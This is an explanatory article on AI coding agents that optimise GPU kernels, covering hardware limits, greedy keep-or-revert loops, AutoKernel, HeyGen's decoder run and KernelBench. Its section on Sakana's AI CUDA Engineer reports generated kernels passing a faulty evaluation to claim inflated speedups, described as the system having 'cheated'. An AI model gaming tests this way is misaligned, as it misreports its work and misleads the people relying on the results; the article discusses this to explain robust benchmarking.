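# Coding agents that optimise machine-learning kernels: automatic testing, measurement and the drift towards small changes

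## Kernels, hardware limits and the loop of proposing, testing and timing

In machine learning, a kernel is a function that runs on a graphics processing unit (GPU) or another accelerator and carries out one operation of a model, such as a matrix multiplication. Running a model means running a long series of kernels, so the model's speed depends heavily on how fast they are. A coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run programs and read the output. In 2025 and 2026, companies and researchers used such agents to speed up kernels. The agent proposes a change, and a fixed program checks that the kernel's output is still correct and measures how long the kernel takes to run. If the new version is correct and faster, it becomes the starting point for the next attempt.

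The survey *Towards Automated Kernel Generation in the Era of LLMs* (Yu, Zang and colleagues, 2026) describes two older ways of producing fast kernels. Experts write them by hand for one kind of GPU, and compilers search automatically through variants within a space that people defined beforehand. An agent is not limited to such a space and can rewrite the whole program, but many agents settle into small edits that have little effect while a much larger gain lies elsewhere. This happens partly because of the hardware and partly because of the rule that decides which edits to keep.

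### How a GPU runs a kernel

A GPU program starts on the CPU, called the host. The host launches a kernel, which runs as many parallel threads, often millions according to NVIDIA's *Programming Model*, each executing its own copy of the kernel's code. The threads form blocks, and each block runs on one of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors, each with its own arithmetic circuits and small memory. Inside a block, the hardware groups threads into warps of 32, and all the threads in a warp execute the same instruction at the same time. If a condition in the code holds for only half of a warp, the other half sits idle until that branch ends.

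GPU memory is arranged in layers, and the smaller layers are faster. The figures below are for the H100, a data-centre GPU with 132 multiprocessors from NVIDIA's Hopper generation. They come from *FlashAttention-3* (Shah, Bikshandi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on one of the kernels discussed later.

| Memory | Who can use it | Capacity | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main memory | every thread | 80 GiB | 3.35 TB/s |
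| L2 cache | every thread, automatically | 50 MiB | 12 TB/s |
| Shared memory | the threads of one block | 228 KiB per multiprocessor | 31 TB/s over the whole chip |
| Registers | one thread | 256 KiB per multiprocessor | higher still |

A GPU's arithmetic circuits also differ in speed. Tensor cores only multiply small blocks of matrices, and on an H100 they reach 989 trillion operations per second (989 TFLOPS) on 16-bit numbers. All other operations run on slower general-purpose units. On the older A100, the tensor cores reach 312 TFLOPS and the general-purpose units 19.5, so an operation outside the tensor cores takes 16 times as long as one inside (Dao, 2023, *FlashAttention-2*).

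CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs. A CUDA programmer usually writes what a single thread does. Triton is an open-source language, embedded in Python, in which the programmer writes what a block of threads does to a piece of data, and the compiler divides the work among the threads.

### Fusion and tiling

Suppose an array `x` holds one billion 16-bit numbers, and a model has to double each one, add 1, and replace negative results with zero. Written as three kernels, and then as one:

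```
three passes:   a[i] = 2 * x[i]
                b[i] = a[i] + 1
                y[i] = max(0, b[i])

one pass:       y[i] = max(0, 2 * x[i] + 1)
```

Each of the three kernels reads 2 GB from main memory and writes 2 GB back. Moving all 12 GB at 3.35 TB/s takes at least 3.6 milliseconds. The single kernel reads 2 GB and writes 2 GB, which needs 1.2 milliseconds. Both versions do the same arithmetic, but combining the kernels, which programmers call fusion, keeps the intermediate results `a` and `b` in registers instead of sending them to main memory.

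Tiling also reduces memory traffic, in operations that use each number many times. In a matrix multiplication, every entry of the first matrix contributes to a whole row of results, and a naive kernel would fetch the entry again for each result. A tiled kernel assigns each block one rectangle of the result, loads the matching pieces of both inputs into shared memory, and reuses them there. MLC's *What Makes a Kernel Fast*, a tutorial from a machine-learning compiler project, calculates the effect for 16-bit data. With a result tile of 16 × 16, one step of the loop performs 32,768 operations on 4,096 bytes of input, or 8 operations per byte. A 64 × 64 tile raises this to 524,288 operations on 16,384 bytes, or 32 per byte. The available registers and shared memory limit the tile size.

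### The roofline

Operations per byte, or arithmetic intensity, is the quantity that decides which part of the hardware holds a kernel back. Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned it into a formula that kernel engineers still use:

```
attainable rate = min(peak arithmetic rate, bandwidth × operations per byte)
```

On an H100 the two terms are equal at 989 / 3.35, or about 295 operations per byte. A kernel is memory-bound below that value and compute-bound above it.

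The fused array kernel does three operations for every four bytes it moves, or 0.75 per byte. Memory bandwidth of 3.35 TB/s therefore limits it to 0.75 × 3.35 = 2.5 TFLOPS, 0.25% of what the tensor cores can do. Removing an instruction would not make it measurably faster, because the arithmetic units spend nearly all their time waiting for data.

By contrast, arithmetic limits the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers. The multiplication takes 2 × 4,096³, or about 137 billion, operations. If the kernel reads each input once and writes the result once, it moves about 101 MB, which gives 1,365 operations per byte. At that ratio, the memory bandwidth would permit more than 4,500 TFLOPS, so the arithmetic rate of 989 TFLOPS is the limit. The arithmetic takes at least 0.139 milliseconds, while the memory traffic could take as little as 0.030 milliseconds. Engineers call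 the minimum time for an operation its "speed of light", and the benchmark SOL-ExecBench uses it as a fixed reference.

The same operation can fall on either side, depending on the batch size. NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* describes a linear layer (a multiplication by a matrix of learned weights) with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs. The layer performs 315 operations per byte when applied to 512 examples at once, but only 1 when applied to a single example. A kernel tuned for the large batch may therefore be a poor choice for the small one. The guide also lists latency as a third limit, because a launch with too few threads leaves most of the chip idle however many operations it performs per byte.

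A roofline is an upper bound, and most kernels start well below it. Williams and colleagues drew further ceilings underneath, one for each optimisation a program might lack. Their example was an AMD processor with a peak of 17.6 billion operations per second. An uneven mix of additions and multiplications lowered the ceiling to 8.8 billion, and code that also made no use of the processor's internal parallelism could not exceed 2.2 billion. The gap between one ceiling and the next is the most that the corresponding optimisation can gain, so a programmer can rank the options before writing any code.

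### Amdahl's law

A kernel is only part of a model. If it accounts for a fraction *f* of the total running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole speeds up by

```
total speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)
```

By Amdahl's law, the total speedup from a faster kernel depends on *f*, the fraction of runtime spent in that kernel. If the kernel becomes twice as fast, the total speedup is 1 / (0.95 + 0.025) = 1.026 at *f* = 5% and 1 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 1.33 at *f* = 50%. Even an infinitely fast kernel would give total speedups of only about 1.05 and 2, respectively. TU Berlin's *GPU Architecture for the Programmer* gives the example of a workload that spends 90% of its time on the GPU, which can run at most ten times faster however much the GPU code improves.

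### Attention, and why engineers keep rewriting it

Several of the best-documented agent runs aim at a single operation, attention. It is the step in which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. For each token (a word or part of one) the model computes three vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of the other tokens and gets one score for each. A function named softmax exponentiates the scores and scales them so that they add up to one. The output for the token is the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers. For all tokens together,

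```
O = softmax(Q Kᵀ / √d) V
```

where *d* is the length of a query or key. A text of *N* tokens has *N*² scores. At 32,768 tokens that is more than a billion, and a model repeats the computation in many parallel copies, or heads.

The standard implementation of attention resembles the three-pass array. One kernel writes the scores to main memory, another reads them, applies softmax and writes the weights, and a third reads the weights and multiplies them by the values. Fusing these kernels is harder than fusing the array passes, because computing even one softmax weight requires the largest score in the row and the sum of the exponentials across the whole row. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) handles this by processing the keys tile by tile and keeping a running maximum and a running sum. When a new tile contains a larger score, the kernel multiplies the old sum and the partial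 output by e^(old maximum − new maximum). The result is exact, and the kernel never stores the full table of scores in main memory.

They measured the effect on an A100 with the attention layer of GPT-2 medium, at 1,024 tokens, including the backward pass that training requires. Arithmetic rose from 66.6 to 75.2 billion operations because the kernel recomputes scores that the old version had stored, so a programmer who counted only arithmetic would have rejected the change. But memory traffic fell from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB, and the running time fell from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds.

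The first FlashAttention reached 25–40% of the A100's peak rate, whereas good matrix multiplications reach 80–90%. Dao traced this to how the kernel divided its work. FlashAttention-2 also splits a long sequence across blocks, which uses more of the multiprocessors, and divides work among warps so that they exchange less data through shared memory. It reached 50–73% of the peak rate.

FlashAttention-2 dropped to 35% utilisation on the newer H100. Hopper GPUs can copy data and multiply matrices in the background while other instructions proceed, but FlashAttention-2 was not designed to use this. In FlashAttention-3, Shah and colleagues assigned some warps to load data and others to compute, a technique called warp specialisation. They also let one group of warps compute its softmax while another used the tensor cores. FlashAttention-3 reached up to 75% utilisation.

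The next generation, Blackwell, changed the balance again, because NVIDIA doubled the tensor cores' rate per cycle and left the exponential unit as it was. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) calculates that, for a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys with *d* = 128, the two matrix multiplications take 1,024 clock cycles on a B200, and the exponentials in the softmax take the same. On Hopper the multiplications took 2,048 cycles, so the exponentials could finish while they ran. Kernels that used Hopper's matrix instructions also had to be rewritten, because Blackwell does not support them. To relieve the exponential unit, FlashAttention-4 also computes exponentials on the ordinary multiply-add units, using a polynomial, and it skips rescaling steps that it does not need. It reached up to 1,613 TFLOPS, or 71% of the peak.

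*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, draft of September 2026) improves on this further by replacing the running maximum with a fixed shift where possible, which removes the corrections altogether. The paper reports a geometric-mean throughput gain of 7.3% across the 24 cases in FlashAttention-4's own test grid. (The geometric mean of *n* speedups is the *n*-th root of their product, and most kernel papers average this way.) The forward pass became 13% faster without a causal mask (the rule that each token may attend only to earlier ones) but 1.5% slower with one.

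### The loop

Most agent systems for kernels have the same basic structure. A fixed program, called the harness, surrounds the agent. The search starts from a working kernel, called the seed, and each version the agent submits is called a candidate.

```
best = seed
best_time = time(seed)

repeat until the budget runs out:
    candidate = agent's edit of best, given the log of past trials
    build the candidate                      -> on failure: log, next trial
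    compare its output with a reference      -> if wrong: log, next trial
    t = typical time over repeated runs
    if t < best_time:
        best = candidate
        best_time = t
    log the result
```

The test compares a candidate kernel's output with that of a slow, trusted reference implementation. It allows a small tolerance because adding floating-point numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals. Timings fluctuate, so repeated runs are necessary. The details vary between systems. AVO, an NVIDIA system that Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran on attention kernels, scores an incorrect candidate as zero and a correct one by its measured throughput. It also keeps a version that only equals the best score so far, so the search can move to a different kernel even when it is no faster.

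Kernel optimisation suits an automated loop of proposing, testing and timing better than most programming tasks do, because a program can check whether a kernel's numerical results are correct and measure how long it takes to run. It can do this hundreds of times overnight without a person present, whereas somebody usually has to read a change to a web application to judge whether it is good. The loop depends on tests that are hard to exploit. The speedups reported for The AI CUDA Engineer, an early system, shrank under better tests.

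A speedup also depends on the baseline, the implementation the new kernel is compared with. An agent that doubles the speed of a poorly optimised kernel may have achieved less than one that beats FlashAttention-4 by 3%.

Hari, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language*, timed an agent through 40 attempts at one problem. Calls to the language model took about 21% of the total time, and compiling, running and profiling took the other 79%. By Amdahl's law, a faster model could have shortened the run by at most about 21%, so it matters how much the agent gains from each trial.

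### Small edits, structural changes and local optima

A micro-optimisation is a local edit, such as unrolling a loop or changing a block size, that keeps the program's design. A structural change alters the algorithm, the movement of data, the division of work, or the layer of the system the agent works on. Fusing three kernels is a structural change, as is FlashAttention's running softmax.

The loop above treats the two very differently, though nothing in it mentions either. Imagine a kernel with two possible designs, each of which improves with tuning. The times are invented, in microseconds:

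| Design | Untuned | After 1 edit | After 2 edits | After 3 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 100 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| New | 110 | 90 | 70 | 55 |

The search starts with a kernel that takes 100 microseconds. If the agent tries the new design straight away, the harness measures 110 microseconds and rejects it. If the agent tunes the present design instead, the harness accepts versions that take 97, 95 and then 94 microseconds. After that, no further edit helps, and the new design still takes 110. Computer scientists call a rule that accepts only immediate gains greedy, and the place where it gets stuck a local optimum. Tuning also makes it harder to switch, because the new design is now 16 microseconds slower than the present one, up from 10 at the start.

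In real kernels, a change fairly often helps only once later changes build on it. MLC notes that warp specialisation may at first only use more of the chip's resources, and that it helps later by making further overlap possible. MLC's *Scaling GEMM with Warp Specialization and Clusters* describes three such steps for one matrix multiplication on a B200. The kernel gets separate warps for loading, multiplying and writing back, then pairs of blocks that share one larger tile, then a second group of warps that reuses data already on the chip. After the third step, it matches cuBLAS, NVIDIA's own library.

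An agent can avoid this trap by making the structural change and tuning it before submitting anything, so that the harness first measures 55 and never 110. A system can also keep developing several lines of kernels at once, including slower ones. Yu and colleagues list a number of frameworks that adopted evolutionary populations for this reason.

A micro-optimisation can still be worth a trial. Going from a 16 × 16 tile to a 64 × 64 one changes only the block size, but in MLC's simplified model it raises operations per byte from 8 to 32. On an H100, that lifts the bandwidth ceiling of the multiplication from 27 to 107 TFLOPS. Here, drift means an agent's tendency to keep trying micro-optimisations that have little effect while larger gains remain available. It tends to appear in the measurements as a plateau, a stretch of trials in which the best result does not improve beyond noise. A plateau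 alone is weak evidence of drift, since a kernel close to its roofline produces one too.

An agent inside the loop may find it hard to tell which of the two it is on. In the three-pass array example, each kernel could already run at full memory bandwidth. A profiler, which reports where a program's time goes, would then show all three kernels at their limit, and no local edit to any of them would gain anything. Fusing them would still make the whole computation three times faster. Hari and colleagues argue that the same is true for agents in general, because profiling describes the current implementation and cannot show whether another one would do much better.

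Another experiment in the same paper tested how an agent performs when it works at a different level of detail. On 59 problems from KernelBench, a public set of kernel tasks, an agent running on the small model GPT-5-mini wrote low-level CUDA code that reached 0.40 times the speed of the PyTorch baseline. With the same number of trials, it reached 1.27 times the baseline speed when it used a compact language to choose tile shapes, schedules and fusions by name. This rose to 1.56 times when the agent also had an estimate of the remaining gap to the hardware's theoretical maximum speed, which it could use to decide what to try next. Most of the low-level code compiled, so failed builds do not explain its slowness. Part of the gain surely came from the expert-written library underneath the compact language, so the experiment does not isolate how much came from using the trials for larger decisions.

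## AutoKernel: an agent edits one file and a harness decides what stays

In March 2026 the developer group RightNow AI released AutoKernel, which speeds up the kernels of models that use PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. AutoKernel follows the basic loop of proposing, testing and timing almost exactly. Its design comes from autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had published earlier that month to improve the training of a small language model.

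### Autoresearch

Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026) divides the work among three files. The first prepares the data and contains the evaluation, and the agent may not change it. The second contains the whole model and its training procedure, which the agent may change freely. The third contains instructions in plain English, which the human edits. Each trial trains the model for five minutes and then measures how many bits the model needs per byte of unseen text. If that number falls, the edit stays. The fixed training time makes large and small models comparable, and it allows about 12 trials an hour, or about 100 a night.

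According to *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 trials in two days and found 20 changes that helped, so about 97% of the trials produced no improvement. Applying all 20 changes made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

The pattern works for any task with a quick automatic score. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) describes it as a frozen dataset, a frozen metric and one editable file, and applies it to matching recordings of Quran recitation with the text. The best program it produced did about ten times better on held-out data than one that engineers had refined over months. An agent run on llama.cpp also built on autoresearch, and its first wave of edits made no difference.

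### One trial, step by step

*AutoKernel* (Jaber and Jaber, 2026) starts with the complete model. A profiler runs it several times, records how much GPU time each kernel takes, and sorts the kernels into nine types, such as matrix multiplication and softmax. The system then uses Amdahl's law to rank the kernels by how much a faster version of each would speed up the whole model.

For each kernel near the top of the ranking, AutoKernel creates a separate file with a working starter version, which serves as the seed. The agent edits this file and nothing else. It saves the edit as a commit in git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, and the harness runs five checks:

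- A smoke test runs the kernel once on a small input. Within a second it catches code that does not compile, outputs of the wrong shape and gross numerical errors.
- A sweep over 8 to 10 input sizes and three number formats catches bugs that appear only at some sizes or in one format.
- Hostile inputs, such as rows of identical large values for softmax, expose numerical instability.
- Three runs on the same input must agree bit for bit. This catches race conditions, in which the result depends on which thread finishes first.
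- Awkward sizes such as 1,023 and 4,097 expose mistakes in handling the elements left over when tiles do not fit evenly.

The third and fourth checks are stricter than a plain comparison with a reference. The determinism check also rejects kernels whose threads add up partial results in whatever order they finish, even if the rounding differences are harmless.

If a candidate passes all five checks, the harness measures its throughput. The candidate stays only if it beats the best version so far by more than 1%. Otherwise a git command deletes the commit, and only an entry in the log remains. The checks, the benchmark and the agent's work take about 30 seconds each, so a trial takes about 90 seconds. This allows 40 trials an hour and 300 to 400 in a ten-hour night.

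The system moves on to the next kernel when it has made five reverts in a row, spent two hours on the current kernel, reached 90% of the GPU's peak, or achieved a twofold speedup. Two hours allows about 80 trials, so an overnight run covers several kernels.

### The measured speedups

Jaber and Jaber measured kernel speeds on an H100 with 16-bit numbers and compared them with two baselines. The first is PyTorch's ordinary "eager" mode, which runs each operation as it comes and uses NVIDIA's cuBLAS library for matrix multiplication. The second is PyTorch's compiler, `torch.compile`, in a mode that tries several kernel configurations. For each kernel type, the table gives the result at the largest published size. A value below 1 means AutoKernel's version was slower than the baseline.

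| Kernel | AutoKernel's time (µs) | Speedup over eager | Speedup over `torch.compile` |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSNorm (rescales vectors) | 96.3 | 5.29× | 2.83× |
| Softmax | 95.9 | 2.82× | 3.44× |
| Cross-entropy (a training loss) | 253.3 | 2.21× | 2.94× |
| Rotary embedding (encodes word positions) | 223.0 | 1.77× | 0.61× |
| Layer normalisation | 51.9 | 1.25× | 3.21× |
| Sum | 52.8 | 0.95× | 3.52× |
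| Matrix multiplication | 5,773.1 | 0.29× | 0.33× |

These are the times of the Triton starter kernels, so the agent's loop did not produce any of the speedups. The table does show how much room the loop has to improve them. The RMSNorm starter already moves data at 83% of the H100's memory bandwidth, so no edit can make it more than about 20% faster. Matrix multiplication has far more room. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices would take 139 microseconds at the H100's peak speed, but eager PyTorch takes 183 and the starter kernel takes 494.

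The choice of baseline can also reverse a result. The sum kernel is 3.52 times as fast as the compiler's version but slightly slower than the ordinary version.

The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. One user's overnight run produced a kernel for summing a long array that took first place on a public leaderboard for the B200, at 44.086 microseconds against 44.249 for the runner-up. That 0.4% margin would count as no improvement under AutoKernel's own 1% rule.

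Another user reported a multiplication kernel for 4-bit numbers that ran 1.63 to 2.15 times as fast as one from CUTLASS, NVIDIA's library of kernel templates. The kernel took a single prompt and about three minutes to produce. The user reported speeds of up to 2,898 TFLOPS on an H100. But the H100's tensor cores have no 4-bit mode, and their 8-bit peak is only about 1,980 TFLOPS, so either the GPU was a different one or the measurement is wrong.

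### The order of the playbook

The agent works from 909 lines of instructions. Their core is a six-tier playbook that lists an expected gain for each of the first five tiers.

| Tier | Examples | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Block sizes | tile dimensions, number of warps | 10–50% |
| 2. Memory access | fetching data early, reading neighbouring addresses together | 10–30% |
| 3. Compute | fusing a final step into the kernel, moving constant work out of loops | 5–15% |
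| 4. Advanced | warp specialisation, splitting one long sum across blocks | 5–20% |
| 5. Hardware-specific | background copying on Hopper GPUs | 5–15% |
| 6. Kernel-specific | running softmax for attention | – |

It makes sense to start with block sizes, because changing one takes a single line, the test is quick, and the effect can be large. But the biggest known gains come from the end of the list. If each of the first five tiers gave the top of its range, a kernel would become 3.1 times as fast. FlashAttention, which depends on the running softmax in the sixth tier, made GPT-2's attention layer 5.7 times as fast.

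People have already done much of the structural work for AutoKernel's own nine kernel types. The starter kernel for attention, for example, includes the running softmax. The order therefore matters less for these types than for an operation whose starter lacks such a design.

The agent does not have to follow the order. After each trial the harness reports whether memory or arithmetic limits the kernel, and the agent can choose a tier accordingly. In Jaber and Jaber's account of a typical RMSNorm run, however, the agent does follow the order. It tries block sizes for the first 5 to 10 trials and memory access for the next 10 to 20, and then fuses a multiplication into the kernel. After 30 to 50 trials, reverts accumulate and the system moves on without reaching the fourth tier.

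The AutoKernel paper attributes the plateau to the hardware limit, which is plausible for RMSNorm. Its figures are rough, since even the low ends of the three gains multiply to 27%, more than the starter kernel had left to gain at the largest size. A matrix multiplication running at 28% of the H100's peak could produce the same run of reverts while still far from the hardware limit.

Kundu, Stoffelen and colleagues (2026) ran a similar single-agent loop in *KernelArc*, with a different playbook. Their agent had eight hours on an H100 to speed up one matrix multiplication, starting from a naive kernel that reached 4.6 TFLOPS. The move to tensor cores and background copying came second in their list, warp specialisation third, and tile scheduling and cache settings last.

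The tensor-core stage, larger tiles and pipelining raised the speed from 19.3 to 541 TFLOPS. Warp specialisation brought it to 617, and changes to the final write-back and to waiting times brought it to 720. Smaller refinements added the last 46, reaching 766 TFLOPS compared with 742 for cuBLAS. Some of those refinements reused prepared data between repeated calls, so Kundu and colleagues do not claim that the kernel itself is faster than NVIDIA's.

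The comparison with AutoKernel does not isolate the effect of the order, because the *KernelArc* playbook was also much more detailed. The choice of model mattered too, as Claude Opus 5 reached 766 TFLOPS while Kimi K3 levelled off near 718 with the same playbook. But the run does show that an agent can make very large structural changes even when only improvements are kept, because the seed was so slow that each big step immediately improved performance.

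### Changes that start out slower

Improving a well-tuned kernel is harder. Suppose an agent replaces a tuned matrix multiplication with a design that uses separate warps for loading and computing, and the first version is 10% slower because the two do not yet overlap properly. AutoKernel deletes the code, so to continue with the idea, the agent has to write it again, guided by a short description in the log. After five failures in a row, which take seven and a half minutes at the usual pace, the system moves to another kernel.

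The agent could avoid this by finishing the whole design before submitting it, but AutoKernel's schedule is based on about 30 seconds of reasoning and coding per trial, which suits changing a block size much better than writing a new design.

The single-file rule prevents some changes. AutoKernel's editable file contains one kernel, whereas the one in Karpathy's project contained the entire model and training procedure. If AutoKernel extracted the three array passes from the earlier example into separate files, the agent could not fuse them without breaking this rule. Jaber and Jaber list fusion across kernels as future work. RightNow AI later released AutoMegaKernel, which compiles a whole model into one kernel.

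Jaber and Jaber give practical reasons for the same rules. With one file, each diff (the record of what changed) stays small and each revert is clean. The agent also cannot make several linked changes in different places, which would be hard to untangle if the kernel became slower. RightNow AI's *AutoKernel* page adds that people can review such diffs. The agent may not edit the benchmark, so it cannot improve its score by altering the test.

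These advantages matter for a program that runs all night without supervision, and they are greatest when the edit is small. A complete rewrite produces a long diff even in a single file, and if the new version is slower, the measurement alone does not show which part slowed it down.

A loop can keep most of these benefits while making it easier to return to unfinished designs. *Autonomous Optimization of Numerical Algorithms by an AI Agent* (2026) applies keep-or-revert to simulations of atoms, but leaves rejected versions in the history that the agent reads, so the agent can resume an abandoned idea from its code. The results also fit the view that greedy loops handle structural changes well when those changes help immediately. Separate runs produced the same main change for each routine, such as replacing Python loops over single atoms with operations on whole arrays, and differed only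 in later refinements.

*KernelArc* has a third option besides keeping or reverting a change. If a correct candidate is almost as fast as the best version, the agent can continue working from it while the faster version stays in an archive. After a set number of trials without improvement, the system prompts the agent to try a different algorithm, programming language or data layout. AutoKernel instead moves on from the kernel when progress stalls in this way.

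The instructions in an adaptation of *autoresearch* for Apple computers also tell an agent that runs out of ideas to combine earlier near-misses and try more radical changes, but they advise it to rewind to an earlier version only very rarely. Kahn reports that Karpathy next planned to have many agents explore different directions in parallel. Some later kernel systems do keep several designs at once.

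### HeyGen's loop

The video company HeyGen used the single-file rule with a wider scope. *Auto-Optim* (Somov, 2026) describes a run in which the coding agent Claude Code sped up the decoder of Wan 2.2, a video model, on one H100. The decoder turns the model's internal representation into video frames. The agent could edit only one file, but that file controlled how the whole decoder ran.

In RightNow AI's description of AutoKernel, the agent runs the benchmark and then keeps or reverts its edit. At HeyGen, the harness made that decision and committed the successful versions. Each candidate also had to reproduce the original video within a fixed tolerance.

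| Version | Decoding time | Gain over previous row |
|---|---|---|
| Original, 32-bit numbers | 14.47 s | – |
| 16-bit numbers | 8.42 s | 1.72× |
| Kernel launches replayed as one recorded sequence, padding moved into the convolutions | 7.42 s | 1.13× |
| `torch.compile` added | 6.64 s | 1.12× |
| Caching rewritten | 4.82 s | 1.38× |
| Last refinements | 4.79 s | 1.01× |

The total speedup is 3.02 times, but more than half of the time saved came from switching to 16-bit numbers. Somov notes that most teams already make that switch, add the compiler and stop. The agent reached 6.64 seconds with those standard steps, and the rest of the run gained a further factor of 1.39, nearly all of it from one edit.

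Before that edit, the agent had stalled. It had been trying compiler flags and tuning modes that each changed the time by a fraction of a percent, although its profiler had already shown the real problem. The decoder's CPU bookkeeping kept interrupting the compiler's capture of the code, so the compiler could fuse only short fragments.

A person then added one line to the instructions saying that changes under 1% count as noise, and that after two such "wins" in a row the agent must make a structural change to whatever takes the most time in the profile. A few trials later, the agent rewrote the caching so that a whole decoder block compiled as one piece.

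Somov wrote in the subtitle that there was no human in the loop, which this intervention seems to contradict. The team had also already reached the same speedup in 105 experiments under human direction, so whoever wrote the new rule had good reason to think that a large gain remained. The later run took only 18 experiments. The timing makes the rule a likely cause of the caching change, but there was no second run without the rule to show whether the agent would have found the change anyway.

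A second agent with no knowledge of the first one's work repeated the measurement, got 4.758 seconds and found no cheating in the code. Somov's claim that the decoder had reached the "hardware floor" is less well supported. He bases it on a GPU utilisation of 99.8%, with almost all the time spent in convolution kernels. Utilisation normally measures how much of the time any kernel was running, however inefficiently, so the convolutions might have been close to their roofline or at half of it. The winning version did not rely on a hand-written kernel, so the run does not show whether new convolution kernels would have been faster.

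## The AI CUDA Engineer: speedups that shrank under better tests

AutoKernel and HeyGen each used their own tests and baselines, so their speedups are hard to compare. Researchers who compare kernel-writing systems mostly use KernelBench (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). Its early versions had faults that made some kernels look far faster than they were. The company Sakana AI learned of these faults in February 2025, after it had published inflated speedups.

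### KernelBench and fast_p

KernelBench has 250 tasks in three levels. Level 1 contains 100 single operations, such as a matrix multiplication. Level 2 contains 100 short sequences of operations that a programmer could fuse, and Level 3 contains 50 complete networks. Each task is a PyTorch program with a function that generates random inputs of a fixed shape. A language model writes a replacement, and the harness compares the two programs' outputs on five random inputs. It then runs each program 100 times and calculates the speedup by dividing the original's mean running time by the replacement's.

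The main score, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the new kernel is correct and more than *p* times as fast as the baseline:

```
fast_p = (1/N) × Σ [kernel i is correct and speedup i > p]
```

The bracket equals 1 if both conditions hold and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model attempts four tasks. Three kernels are correct, with speedups of 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5, and the fourth is wrong. Then fast_0 is 75%, fast_1 is 50% and fast_2 is 25%.

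A single false result affects some scores much more than others. If 99 of 100 kernels match PyTorch's speed and the last is wrongly measured as 374 times faster because of a faulty test, the arithmetic mean speedup is 4.73 and the geometric mean is 1.06. The median stays at 1, and fast_1 is 1%.

In early 2025, models beat ordinary PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. DeepSeek R1 beat it on 12%, 36% and 2% of tasks at the three levels with one attempt per task, and on 43%, 72% and 18% when it could revise its code over ten turns using error messages and profiles.

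Writing correct kernels is no longer the obstacle. PyTorch's *KernelAgent* describes an agent system that wrote correct kernels for all 250 tasks. Kernels from a later version ran the Level 1 tasks 1.56 times as fast as PyTorch's compiler in its default mode. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without an agent loop, solved at least 96% of the tasks at every level within five attempts. How often such kernels are faster depends on the test.

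### Sakana's claim and its correction

Sakana AI, based in Tokyo, presented The AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. Lange, Prasad and colleagues explain in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (2025) that the system translated each PyTorch task into a working CUDA kernel and then improved it by evolutionary search. In each round, several language models received up to five earlier correct kernels, ordered from slowest to fastest, and generated four new ones. An archive of kernels from other tasks supplied further examples. Each kernel cost about $15 in model fees.

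The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's for 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52 times among those. Sakana AI advertised much larger speedups of 381 times for instance normalisation, which rescales the channels of an image, and 147 times for multiplying triangular matrices. The company also promised gains of 10 to 100 times on common operations, according to Halfacree (2025) in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

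The roofline already gave reason to doubt the largest figure. A true speedup of 381 would mean PyTorch's version ran at no more than 0.26% of the hardware limit. Instance normalisation is a simple operation that mostly moves data, and a standard library is unlikely to leave that much bandwidth unused.

A Twitter user, main_horse, tested the published kernels and helped Sakana find the cause, a memory fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels pass without a real check of their output. Sakana conceded this within days. It added that the system could find other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks, apologised to readers and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, told Nikkei Asia that the gain would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level", according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times, whereas Sakana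 had announced 10 to 100 times.

Sakana could have known about the risk, because six days before its announcement METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had described a very similar memory fault and removed dozens of flawed tasks from KernelBench. Lange and colleagues cited that study but kept all the tasks to compare their results with KernelBench's. They checked their fastest kernels separately for accuracy and for trivial code, but false results still got through.

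In the first paper, Lange and colleagues also observed that the language models kept proposing similar optimisations and may have missed more inventive ones. To counter this, the system sometimes prompted a model to combine kernels from different clusters in the archive. The most striking evidence that this helped came from lower triangular matrix multiplication, where frequent combination gave a speedup of more than 4 and the other settings stayed below 1. But Sakana's revised paper lists that task among the compromised ones, so the result is weak support for the method.

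### What remained in the revised paper

Lange, Sun and colleagues published the revision in September 2025 as *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*. They ran a newer version of the system on the 200 tasks of Levels 1 and 2 and measured an average speedup of 3.13. After they excluded all the tasks they considered contaminated, the average fell to 1.49, which is within Ha's range.

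The revised system used newer models and the second average covers fewer tasks, so the fall from 3.13 to 1.49 does not measure how much of the February claim was false. The paper lists 19 compromised tasks at Level 1 and 69 at Level 2, which left 112 of the 200. If both figures are ordinary means, the system averaged a speedup of about 5 on the tasks that Lange and colleagues removed.

Of those 88 tasks, 74 were on the list because the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet had judged their baseline PyTorch code inefficient or partly redundant. A language model's judgement is a loose criterion, and it may have removed some fair tasks too.

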